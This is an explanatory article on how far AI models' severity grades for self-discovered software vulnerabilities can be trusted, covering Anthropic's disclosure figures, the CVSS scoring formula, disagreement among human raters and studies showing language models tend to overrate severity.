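# Can AI models be trusted to grade the severity of the vulnerabilities they find?

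## What a severity grade is and what it decides

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do harm, such as leaking private data, crashing a server or taking control of a machine. A severity grade rates how much harm the flaw could do, usually as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Security researchers used to find and grade most vulnerabilities themselves. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now find vulnerabilities by reading and running code, and they grade their findings before any person has looked at them.

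The fullest public record of this work comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models search open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November 2, 2026, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Maintainers, the people responsible for each piece of software, had received reports of 5,087 findings, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked, and had patched 629. About 28,000 findings had been neither reviewed by a firm nor reported to a maintainer. Anthropic says human review limits the pace of the whole process, so someone has to choose which findings to open next, and the model's own grade is the easiest guide to obtain.

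### From a suspicion to a patch

A finding in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use, shows how the process works. The library can encrypt traffic with a cipher called ARIA, in a mode that needs a new number, called a nonce, for every message. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind much of this work, found that the code reused nonces, which can expose the messages' contents.

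A suspicion like this enters the count as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produces, before any triage (the sorting that determines what people examine, report or fix first). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generates candidates. The team puts a program and its source code in a sealed container, gives the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability, and leaves it to read, run and debug the code. Many copies of the model work at once, each on a different file. Before the search, the model ranks every file from 1 (least likely to hold interesting bugs) to 5 (most likely), and the copies start with the highest-ranked files. This ranking is a judgment about where to look rather than a severity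 grade, but it can still mean that a bug in a file ranked 1 never becomes a finding.

When the model finds a possible vulnerability, it writes a report with steps to reproduce the problem and a proof of concept, which is an input or a piece of code that triggers the flaw. For memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved, reproducing the problem is almost enough to show that the flaw is real, because a tool called Address Sanitizer detects the error as it happens. The nonce flaw is not a memory error. Its public record, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, lists it as found by static analysis (reading the code without running it) and not yet reproduced, with no triggering input attached.

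Next, Carlini's team gives each report to a fresh copy of the model and asks whether the bug is real and interesting. This step is meant to filter out bugs that are technically valid but affect only one user in a million under unusual conditions. The model's assessment of a bug's importance can therefore eliminate a finding before any human reads it.

Claude graded the wolfSSL flaw High when it first analyzed it, before any outside review. In the process that Carlini and colleagues describe, the highest-severity findings go on to professional human reviewers, so Claude's grade helps decide whether a person examines a finding. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reviewers reproduce the problem, grade it again, check whether a fix already exists, and write a detailed report for the maintainers. The reviewing firm also graded the wolfSSL flaw High, but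 wolfSSL's maintainers settled on Medium. The flaw now has the public identifier CVE-2026-5446. Maintainers often apply their own severity rules, which Claude cannot see when it assigns a grade.

After reporting vulnerabilities, Anthropic's staff follow up with maintainers according to the severity of the findings and how many reports those maintainers already have. The publication date also depends on severity. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers reports from January 1, 2027, the company aims to publish details of Critical and High vulnerabilities after 30 days and of all others after 45, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. (The earlier policy gave everyone 90 days.) The company generally defers to the maintainer in a dispute over severity, so a flaw like the one in wolfSSL would get 45 days instead of 30.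 If attackers are already using a flaw, the target drops to 7 days whatever the grade. Otherwise, if the maintainer never answers, the target in practice depends on Claude's grade or the firm's.

Some maintainers ask for findings that no outside firm has checked, so Claude's grade is the only one they have when the report arrives. By May, Anthropic had sent out 1,129 such reports, 175 of which Claude had graded High or Critical. Anthropic also relied on Claude's grades for these reports when it estimated that 530 High and Critical bugs had been disclosed by that date.

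Patching is the last step and takes the longest to appear in the counts. The 629 patches amount to about 12% of the reported findings, and a released patch protects only the users who install it.

### Four questions about one bug

Readers can easily take a "High" grade to mean that the bug is real, that it would do great harm, that an attacker could use it, and that somebody soon will. Different evidence bears on each of these claims.

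Reproduction and review establish whether a bug is real. The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they examined, or 94.2%. A confirmed finding may still not be worth anyone's time, because Anthropic's count includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the code is rarely reachable or the attack falls outside what the project tries to defend against. The rate also depends on the setting. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Axios that about 30% of the findings from several frontier models across its products were false (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*). That share fell as the company taught the models about the environment they were searching.

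Severity, strictly speaking, is how bad the bug would be. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions about a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), long the main public source of these scores. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes CVSS as a measure of severity and "not a measure of risk". The NVD's scores cover a flaw's innate characteristics and leave out how much it would matter to a particular organization. A high score can also result from missing information, because NIST's scorers assume the worst and assign 10.0 when a vendor publishes no details.

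In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the security researcher Patrick Garrity complained in June that Anthropic's public list of findings gives grades from Claude, the firm and the maintainer without the CVSS answers behind them. An outsider therefore cannot tell why a finding was graded High, or whether the three assessors used the same scale.

A bug's exploitability is whether an attacker could use it. In *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ties it to factors such as whether the flaw is reachable over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much skill the attack takes. Exploitability feeds into severity, which is one reason people confuse the two. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service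 relies on. A video frame cut into 65,536 slices makes the decoder write a few bytes outside its memory. Although FFmpeg is so widely used, Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw Critical, because they thought it would be hard to turn those few bytes into a working attack. They also report a flaw that lets a program inside a virtual machine write into the memory of the computer hosting it, which cloud providers depend on virtual machines to prevent. The model could not build a working exploit for this flaw. Its failure is some evidence that the attack is hard, but rather weak evidence that nobody else could manage it.

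The tools for judging whether attackers will use a bug start from its CVE, the public identifier that a vendor, an open-source project or another authorized body assigns to a disclosed vulnerability. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, for example, lists CVEs that have a clear remedy and reliable evidence of real attacks. A failed attack counts as evidence, even one against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept does not.

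KEV records attacks that have already happened. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that a published CVE will be exploited within the next 30 days. It uses about 1,400 signals, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Its fifth version, due for release on June 15, 2026, scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* argues for keeping such forecasts separate from severity, because a rule of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more covers over half of all published vulnerabilities, and attackers use only a small fraction of those. Empirical Security trains EPSS and sells support for it, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

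KEV and EPSS are of little help with a flaw that a model has just found. The flaw has no CVE, so it has no EPSS score and cannot be in the KEV catalog. Until disclosure, the person sorting findings has only what the model reported, which is a description, a grade, and perhaps a proof of concept.

### Ordering a queue and removing things from it

US federal agencies now sort published vulnerabilities by a rule that keeps several of these questions separate. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that bases the deadline for a fix on four factors. Inside Privacy lists them as whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. A flaw that meets all four conditions must be fixed within three days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive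 orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analyzed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Those 60% wait, but they stay on the list. A grade that only orders a queue also delays findings without dropping them. If the grade is wrong, an attacker may find the flaw during the delay, but somebody eventually opens the finding and can correct the grade.

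A severity gate is a rule that sends a finding to a human only if the model's grade reaches a set level. Anthropic does not run a strict gate at the review stage. The firms have examined several hundred findings that Claude graded Medium or Low, and most of the unreviewed reports that maintainers had requested by May carried those grades too. But a queue that grows faster than people can work through it has a similar effect, because findings near the bottom may well never be reviewed. In June, when the dashboard listed 23,019 candidates, Garrity calculated that reporting the whole backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of roughly the first 60 days. By November the dashboard listed nearly 15,000 more, an increase larger than the total number of findings the firms had ever reviewed, though the later count also covers other Claude models.

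Excluding findings by severity grade takes better evidence than ordering them, partly because exclusion requires the grades themselves to be correct, while ordering depends only on how findings compare with one another. If a model graded every bug one level too low, a reviewer working down the list would still see the Critical bugs first. But a rule that discarded everything graded below High would discard every bug that was truly High.

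Using the grades as a gate also requires them to be right about the findings that people check least. The firms have mostly agreed with Claude's grades on the findings they reviewed, but of the 1,868 findings for which Anthropic publishes both grades, Claude had graded 1,430 High or Critical and only 34 Low. Among all 23,019 candidates in May, the model estimated that 16,817 were Medium or Low. If one in a hundred of those was actually High or Critical, a gate at High would have hidden about 168 serious vulnerabilities from reviewers. Reviewers can correct a grade that is too high when they check the finding, but the gate would have kept them from checking these.

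Another problem with grading bugs one at a time is that attackers combine them. Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained together four vulnerabilities, and researchers at Palo Alto Networks told Axios that the models were getting better at linking seemingly low-severity flaws into workable attacks. A gate that treats each bug separately may discard one that matters only in combination with others.

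Organizations can be more or less open about which vulnerabilities they exclude. NIST used to try to add scores and other details to every CVE in the NVD. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST stopped trying in April 2026 (NIST, 2026). It now prioritizes flaws in the KEV catalog, in software that federal agencies use, and in software the government classes as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). It labels the rest "Lowest Priority". NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, but every CVE stays on the public list, and anyone can write to NIST to request a review of a dangerous flaw they think it missed.

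Maintainers cannot make such an appeal when a model has graded a finding but nobody has told them about it. Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries in November, covering findings the company has reported or plans to report. About 30,000 candidates had no entry. More may come to depend on the model's grade, too. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its requirements for human review, and promised that the company would announce any such change first.

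## How far human raters agree on severity

Claude and an outside security firm both graded wolfSSL's nonce flaw High, but the library's maintainers later settled on Medium. Claude and the firm may have been wrong, but if competent people often differ by one level on the same flaw, the mismatch is weak evidence against Claude. Testing a model against a person's grades therefore requires knowing how often people disagree. Researchers who measured this for CVSS found that experienced users disagree with one another very often, and that they also disagree with their own grades from a few months earlier.

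### How eight answers become a score

Most of this research concerns version 3 of CVSS. To score a flaw, a person answers eight questions about it. Four cover how hard the attack is. Three cover the harm to confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether the attacker can change it) and availability (whether the attacker can stop the system from working). The remaining question, called Scope, is whether the harm can spread beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component. Each answer except Scope has a fixed weight, which Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list as follows:

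| Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector: where must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, Adjacent network 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity: does the attack need special preparation? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required: what kind of account does the attacker need first? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction: does another person have to take part? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
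| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability: how much of each is lost? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Scope: can the harm cross a security boundary? | Unchanged, or Changed (which alters the formula and two of the privilege weights) |

The result is called the base score. For a flaw with unchanged Scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives this formula:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]
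- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place (or 0 if Impact is 0)

Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet alter a server's data without logging in or needing help from a user, but doesn't let them read the data or take the server down. Scorers write this flaw as AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N. Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5 and is rated High.

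A second scorer might think that an attacker who can alter the data can also read it. Rating confidentiality High as well raises Impact to 5.18 and the score to 9.1, which is Critical. A third might agree with the first about the harm but think the attacker needs an administrator's account, which lowers Exploitability to 1.23 and the score to 4.9, which is Medium. The second and third scorers each differ from the first on only one answer, but the three scorers give the same flaw three different grades.

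### The case for the formula

The CVSS formula uses numbers like 6.42 and 8.22 that the specification doesn't explain, and the version for changed Scope has a term raised to the 15th power. According to Mell and colleagues, the group that maintains CVSS graded a set of real vulnerabilities by hand, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would reproduce the grades. No equation fit perfectly, so the specification allows for an error of up to 0.5 points.

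Mell's team tested whether CVSS scores reflect the maintainers' judgment. Twelve of the maintainers compared 66 combinations of answers, which together cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. For each pair, the expert either chose the more severe combination and marked whether the gap was large, or called the two equal. The researchers merged the twelve rankings by a voting procedure, then found the set of scores closest to the real CVSS scores that fit the merged ranking. The real scores differed from these by only 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

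This is good evidence that the formula does what its maintainers want, so an organization can use it without understanding the constants. But the experts in this test started from finished sets of answers. They didn't have to read about a vulnerability and choose the answers themselves, which is where most of the disagreement comes from. In the worked example, changing one answer moved the score by 1.6 or 2.6 points, more than ten times the formula's average error.

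### What 196 users did with the same vulnerabilities

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS in their work and had about six years' experience on average. Each participant scored four of the study's eight vulnerabilities from short written descriptions. The researchers focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because experienced scorers had told them these cause arguments.

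Two of the flaws involved a malicious image inside a PDF file, one in Chrome and one in Adobe Acrobat. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, counts the Chrome flaw as a Network attack and the Acrobat flaw as Local, since Acrobat opens a document already on the machine. Of 99 participants, 70 chose Network for Chrome, but only 59 chose Local for Acrobat. Several argued that the PDF would have come from the network anyway.

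Participants had trouble rating User Interaction for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" kind, the victim has to click a crafted link. In the "stored" kind, the attacker plants the code on a page, and it runs when someone opens that page. FIRST counts opening the page as interaction, so both kinds should be rated Required. Of 97 participants, 73 chose Required for the reflected flaw and 57 chose it for the stored one.

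Participants' answers on Scope had little to do with the right answer. For each of the five vulnerabilities where Scope was examined, about 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. Of 97 people, 38 chose Changed for the reflected scripting flaw, where it was correct, and 34 chose it for a flaw that let attackers send commands to a database, where it was wrong. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to getting 10 coin tosses.

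These differences carried through to the final grades. The team released its raw counts as *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, which give the number of participants whose answers led to each level:

| Vulnerability | Published score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting, reflected | 6.1 (Medium) | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 |
| Cross-site scripting, stored | 5.4 (Medium) | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 |
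| Database commands (SQL injection) | 7.2 (High) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 |
| Server reveals its software version | 5.3 (Medium) | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 |
| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | 7.8 (High) | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 |
| Malicious PDF in Chrome | 8.8 (High) | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 |
| Banking app skips a certificate check | 7.4 (High) | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 |
| Router cookie lacks a protective setting | 6.1 (Medium) | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 |

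The 97 people who scored the reflected cross-site scripting flaw gave it ratings from None to Critical, and barely half agreed with the NVD's rating of Medium. Across all eight vulnerabilities, participants chose the published level in 429 of 784 assessments, or 55%. Two participants picked at random would have agreed with each other only about 41% of the time. The banking app is the most worrying case for a severity gate set at High, because 51 people's grades would have let it through and 48 would have stopped it.

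Scope and User Interaction explain only part of the spread. On the reflected scripting flaw, 35 people rated the loss of confidentiality High, 48 Low and 14 None, and they were almost as divided over integrity. Wunder and colleagues left these questions out of their main analysis because the answers depend on context that a short description can't supply. But they can affect the grade more than Scope or User Interaction. The NVD's answers give the flaw a score of 6.1, which is Medium. Changing Scope to Unchanged lowers the score to 5.4, which is still Medium. Changing both confidentiality and integrity from Low to High instead raises it to 9.3, which is Critical.

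Some people also work backwards from the score they want. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing physical access as the attack route so that the result would be Low.

Neither years of using CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of its documents predicted correct answers on the three disputed questions. People who consulted the documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The official rule is to assume the reasonable worst case when judging harm, but only 65 of the 196 participants said they usually did so. Another 121 said they considered a realistic scenario.

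Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original vulnerabilities again, mixed in with two new ones. The descriptions were the same, but 68% of these participants changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated grades, 51 changed, 27 upward and 24 downward. The near-even split suggests that the participants were inconsistent, rather than stricter or more lenient than before.

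These figures probably overstate the disagreement in everyday work. The researchers picked vulnerabilities they expected to be contentious, and two of the eight (the version number and the cookie setting) arguably aren't vulnerabilities. The participants also scored the vulnerabilities alone, from descriptions a few sentences long, whereas over half said that coworkers always or often review their scores. Still, a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi, which drew most of its cases at random, found similar disagreement. Wunder and colleagues report that 38% of the survey's assessments, made under an older version of CVSS, differed in severity from the NVD's.

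In the survey, 169 of the 196 CVSS users agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, and 157 still found the system helpful for assessing vulnerabilities. Several valued it as a common language for discussing severity with customers, which doesn't require exact scores.

### Inconsistent entries in the NVD

The NVD's scores come from professionals who do this all day, but they sometimes score similar flaws differently. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues took 124,034 entries with version 3 scores, used machine learning to group those with similar descriptions, and split the groups further by details such as the type of flaw and the access an attacker needs. If any score in a group differed from the rest, they counted the group as inconsistent. This gave 12,866 inconsistent entries, about 10% of the total. The scores differed most often on Privileges Required, which varied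 in about half of the inconsistent groups.

Some of these disagreements are plainly scoring errors. Two entries for cross-site scripting flaws had the same description, in which the attacker has to persuade a user to click a link, but one had User Interaction set to Required and the other had it set to None.

The total of 12,866 is not a count of wrong scores. It includes differences of any size, and the grouping method agreed with the researchers' own hand-sorting only 79% of the time. In the paper's leading example, the scores turned out to be right. Three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product had scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5 but the same description of an attack that lets an outsider run code remotely. The researchers read the underlying reports and found that only the first flaw fit the description. The second let an attacker crash the service, and the third required access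 to the machine. Someone had apparently copied the first description into the other two entries.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023 (Red Hat, *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release*, 2023). It removes the Scope metric and has scorers rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. User Interaction can now be None, Passive or Active, and Passive seems to suit a victim who only opens an infected page. A new metric, Attack Requirements, separates the conditions an attack needs from the effort of getting around defenses.

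The maintainers also replaced the old formula. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that they sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and repeatedly asked experts which of two groups was more severe. They then ranked the groups using Elo, the chess rating method. To decide where Medium ends and High begins, they asked for opinions from a group of more than 30 members. Five replied, and the official boundaries are the average of their choices.

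Dropping Scope should remove a good deal of disagreement among scorers. But they now have to judge confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, and the people in Wunder's survey already disagreed about those.

### When maintainers and outside scorers disagree

Disagreement causes problems once other people act on the scores. curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, has more than 20 billion installations, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025). The curl security team grades its own vulnerabilities from Low to Critical by discussion and doesn't use CVSS. But when a published CVE has no CVSS score, a US agency may add one. The NVD used to add most of these scores, and CISA took over in 2024 after the NVD fell behind, according to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*.

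In December 2024 the curl team published CVE-2024-11053 and graded it Low, because an attack would need an unusual set of circumstances. CISA scored it 9.1, and news sites began to report a critical flaw in curl, though the project itself had not announced one since 2013. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of December 20, 2024, he heard about the score on a Sunday afternoon and sent CISA a correction proposing 5.3, a figure he could get the scoring calculator to produce. Within hours CISA went further and changed the score to 3.4 without explanation, moving the same flaw from Critical to Low.

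A similar dispute arose earlier over another flaw, CVE-2023-27536, which the team graded Low in 2023 and the NVD scored 9.8. After a complaint, the NVD lowered the score to 7.5, which Stenberg still considered far too high in his post *CVE-2023-27536*.

Stenberg blames the scorers' lack of knowledge, since nobody at CISA can be an expert in all the software behind more than 40,000 CVEs a year. He also blames the CVSS questions, which don't cover how few people use the affected feature and which he thinks push up the score of any network tool. Security scanners then flag every flaw above a set score, and some companies have contracts that require them to deal with those alerts within a fixed number of days. He doesn't expect CVSS 4.0 to help, because he thinks one number can't describe a flaw in software that people use in so many different ways.

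Some readers who replied to Stenberg raised good objections. One asked how the curl team could be confident in its own grades when it has no control over how people use curl. A flaw that hardly matters to most users may be critical for a few. Others pointed out that organizations are supposed to adjust the base score to their own circumstances, but in Wunder's survey, 108 of the 196 participants said their workplace mainly used it unchanged. FIRST now explicitly allows several base scores for a flaw that affects different versions or platforms, which partly addresses Stenberg's complaint.

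I think the December dispute is also better evidence against the scorers than against the formula. CISA's final score of 3.4 matches the curl team's rating of Low, so the formula could produce that rating when the scorer chose suitable inputs.

### Testing a model against human grades

If people disagree this much, a model can't match all of them. Suppose a researcher tested a model on the eight vulnerabilities in Wunder's survey and, for each one, treated a randomly chosen participant's grade as correct. The best strategy would be to give each vulnerability its most popular grade, which would be right only about 55% of the time. A model with that score would look mediocre, though no grader could be expected to do better. The limit would be higher for less contentious vulnerabilities, or for labels that several people had agreed on, but it would rarely be 100%.

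The limit also depends on what the model reads. The three Hewlett Packard Enterprise flaws had identical descriptions but three different severity levels, all of them correct. A model that saw only the descriptions and always graded the same text the same way could grade only one of the flaws correctly.

High agreement can mislead too. If all the labels come from one organization with steady habits, a model may learn those habits and match the labels more often than an independent expert would. A model that had learned to assume the worst about every network tool might have agreed with CISA's original 9.1 for curl. But by the following Monday the rating had changed to Low, and the same answer would have counted as wrong.

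A fairer test would have several people grade each finding independently, without seeing the model's grade, and report how often they agree with each other and with the model. If two reviewers agree 60% of the time and the model agrees with each of them 60% of the time, the model is about as consistent with the reviewers as they are with each other. The model's grades could still be wrong, since people and models can make the same mistake. The size and direction of the errors also matter, because a model that usually grades too high could have the same agreement rate as one that usually grades too low.

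It would also help to record the answers behind each grade, as Garrity wanted Anthropic to do. FIRST already requires this of anyone who publishes CVSS scores. With the answers for the wolfSSL flaw, an outsider could see whether the maintainers thought the attack was harder, or the harm smaller, than Claude did, and then check that point against the code.

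## How language models score severity, and where they go wrong

A language model can score a vulnerability by following the same steps as a person. It reads a description of the flaw, answers each of the eight CVSS questions, and either calculates the score itself or passes the answers to a program that applies the formula. Some systems ask the model for a score directly, so a reviewer has no individual answers to check.

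How accurately a model scores severity depends heavily on the text it is given. Most researchers have tested models on the descriptions in public CVE entries, which run to a few hundred characters and are written by someone who already understood the flaw. A model that has just found a bug has no such description. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, trained on NVD descriptions, on the rough public reports that appear before a flaw has a CVE. Its average error rose 47%, from 0.89 points to 1.31. Models therefore probably grade raw findings less accurately than tests on CVE descriptions suggest. A review, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), also cites a study of batches of vulnerabilities in which severity judgments shifted with the product and the other reports in the batch.

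### Eight models and 240 bug reports

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested models on 240 full reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outside researchers for vulnerabilities in AI software. A typical report has a description, steps to reproduce the problem, a proof of concept and the researcher's account of the harm. The researcher and the vendor had agreed on a complete set of CVSS answers for each report, which the study treats as correct. Based on these answers, 43 reports are Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and one None.

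The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and three small models that a company could run on its own machines. Feng's team tried four prompts: a plain request for a score, a request to reason through the questions first, and a version of each with a worked example (few-shot prompting). DeepSeek-R1 reasons by default, so the team gave it only two of the prompts, which left 30 combinations of model and prompt.

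The best combinations gave the right level for 49.58% of the reports. Answering Medium every time would have been right for 39.17%, and a simple statistical method based on word frequencies was right for 42.92%. With 240 reports, the margin of error is about six points, so the best combinations clearly beat a constant answer but only just beat the word-frequency method.

The errors were mostly overestimates. Depending on the combination, the model scored 45% to 91% of the reports above the agreed score and 7% to 48% below it. The combination that scored 48% too low can have scored at most 52% too high, so at least one was fairly balanced. Between 5% and 42% of predictions missed by two levels or more, for example by calling a Low flaw High.

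The models did worst on Low-severity reports. Under few-shot prompting, no model recognized more than one of the 25. Feng and colleagues suggest that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires ruling out every worse attack, and bug reports rarely contain the evidence for that. The models differed widely in how many reports they rated Critical. One small model rated only 2 Critical, and GPT-3.5-turbo rated 46, close to the true count of 43.

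### Three misreadings

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng's team read the models' reasoning on four of the reports and tested the models on an example from the CVSS specification. They found three kinds of mistake.

The first error is treating possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files on a server. The researcher added that an attacker could use it to, for example, plant login keys or a page that runs the attacker's commands. The agreed rating for loss of confidentiality is None, because the flaw itself discloses no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss High. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would let them read data.

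That chain of reasoning is plausible, since someone who can plant a login key can probably read files too. Feng and colleagues concede that CVSS doesn't define how far a scorer should follow such a chain. But a model that follows every chain to its end will give nearly every flaw a high score.

The second mistake is treating large harm as a change of Scope. The CVSS specification describes a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The official answer is Unchanged, because Word and the files it opens fall under the same security authority. All eight models answered Changed, which selects the version of the formula that gives higher scores.

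Models can also get Scope wrong in the other direction, which lowers the score. In *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 on 72 reports of stored cross-site scripting. The NVD scores the Scope of these flaws as Changed, because the harm passes from the server to a visitor's browser. Without worked examples, the best of the three models got 11 of the 72 right. Worked examples raised the number of correct answers to 59. The models seem to lack information about where scorers draw the boundary, much like the people in Wunder's survey.

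The third mistake is assuming the worst case when a report leaves out facts. A report on a flaw in a code library, for example, may not mention whether outsiders can reach the vulnerable function over a network, because that depends on the programs that use the library. The models often noted that a report was incomplete and then graded the flaw higher. GPT-4o described this as being conservative.

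Feng and colleagues count it as an error when a model assumes the worst about a missing fact, because they read CVSS as treating such facts as unknown. But NIST also assumes the worst when a vendor publishes no details, and the CVSS guide applies its "reasonable worst case" rule to libraries. So some of the models' worst-case answers may follow common practice and count as errors only because the vendor and researcher chose differently.

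The evidence for these three causes is thin. The 240 reports show the direction of the errors, but the explanations come from only four reports and the Word example. None of this evidence comes from models grading vulnerabilities they found themselves. When a model like Claude grades its own finding, it also writes the report, so its own description of what an attacker could do might mislead it in the same way.

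### Does overstatement hold elsewhere?

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) also found overstatement with a different scoring system, SSVC, a decision tree developed by CISA and Carnegie Mellon University. Its questions are whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much harm the attack would do to the organization's mission or to people. The answers lead to one of four actions, from Track (keep an eye on it) to Act (fix it immediately).

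The team took 384 vulnerabilities that CISA had already assessed and invented three organizations: a power plant (high stakes), a supermarket (medium) and a leisure center (low). They tested four inexpensive models with 12 styles of prompt, three times each, for 165,888 queries in all. Every model recommended actions that were too urgent more often than actions that were not urgent enough. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash made more correct recommendations (about 22,200) than overly urgent ones (11,900). For the power plant, the models' exact agreement with the reference answers was between 0.06 and 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers supplied part of the reference answers themselves, because CISA's data doesn't cover the harm to a particular organization.

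Models that see only code can err the other way. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study with Cisco and Microsoft, tested models on assigning CVSS scores directly from C and C++ snippets of 50 to 300 characters. The smaller CodeLlama model tended to answer Medium, while the larger CodeLlama model and GPT-4o-mini almost never answered Critical.

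The results don't really support the researchers' conclusion that small local models are a practical aid for sorting vulnerabilities. GPT-4o-mini did best, with a mean squared error of 3.08, or a typical miss of about 1.75 points. The true scores in that test had a standard deviation of 1.79, so giving every snippet the average score would have produced a mean squared error of about 3.2. The best CodeLlama result was 4.90, which is worse than using the average.

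The snippets didn't describe what an attacker could do, which may be why the models didn't inflate the scores. But the models were also small, and 300 characters is very little code. *VulStamp* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how looking at too little code can lead a tool to underrate a flaw. In the image tool ImageMagick, a file name that began with a vertical bar could run as a command on the machine. An earlier grading tool rated the flaw low-risk because it looked only at the vulnerable function, and nothing there showed that an attacker could choose the file name.

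Shen's team instead traces where the data comes from and where it goes, and removes unrelated code. GPT-3.5 then writes a short note on how an attacker could use the flaw and what harm would follow, and a second, specially trained model grades its severity. On 6,769 real vulnerabilities, this method scored 21.6% higher than the earlier tool on a combined measure of precision and recall. Models that search for vulnerabilities themselves can usually read the whole program, so missing this kind of context is harder to justify in their case.

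### A newer model on four reports

Most of the models in these studies were old by late 2026. Feng and colleagues left out the newest models, partly because of cost. They argue that their findings don't depend on the model, since DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o despite its built-in reasoning, but that comparison is weak evidence about models released much later.

In a small trial, Claude Opus 5.5, which had a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which had no tools, each scored four reports. Opus 5.5 calculated every score correctly, whereas older models had made arithmetic mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Llama, for example, had both written 9.8 for answers that lead to a score of 10.0. A current frontier model also answered the Word question correctly, though it may simply have remembered the specification.

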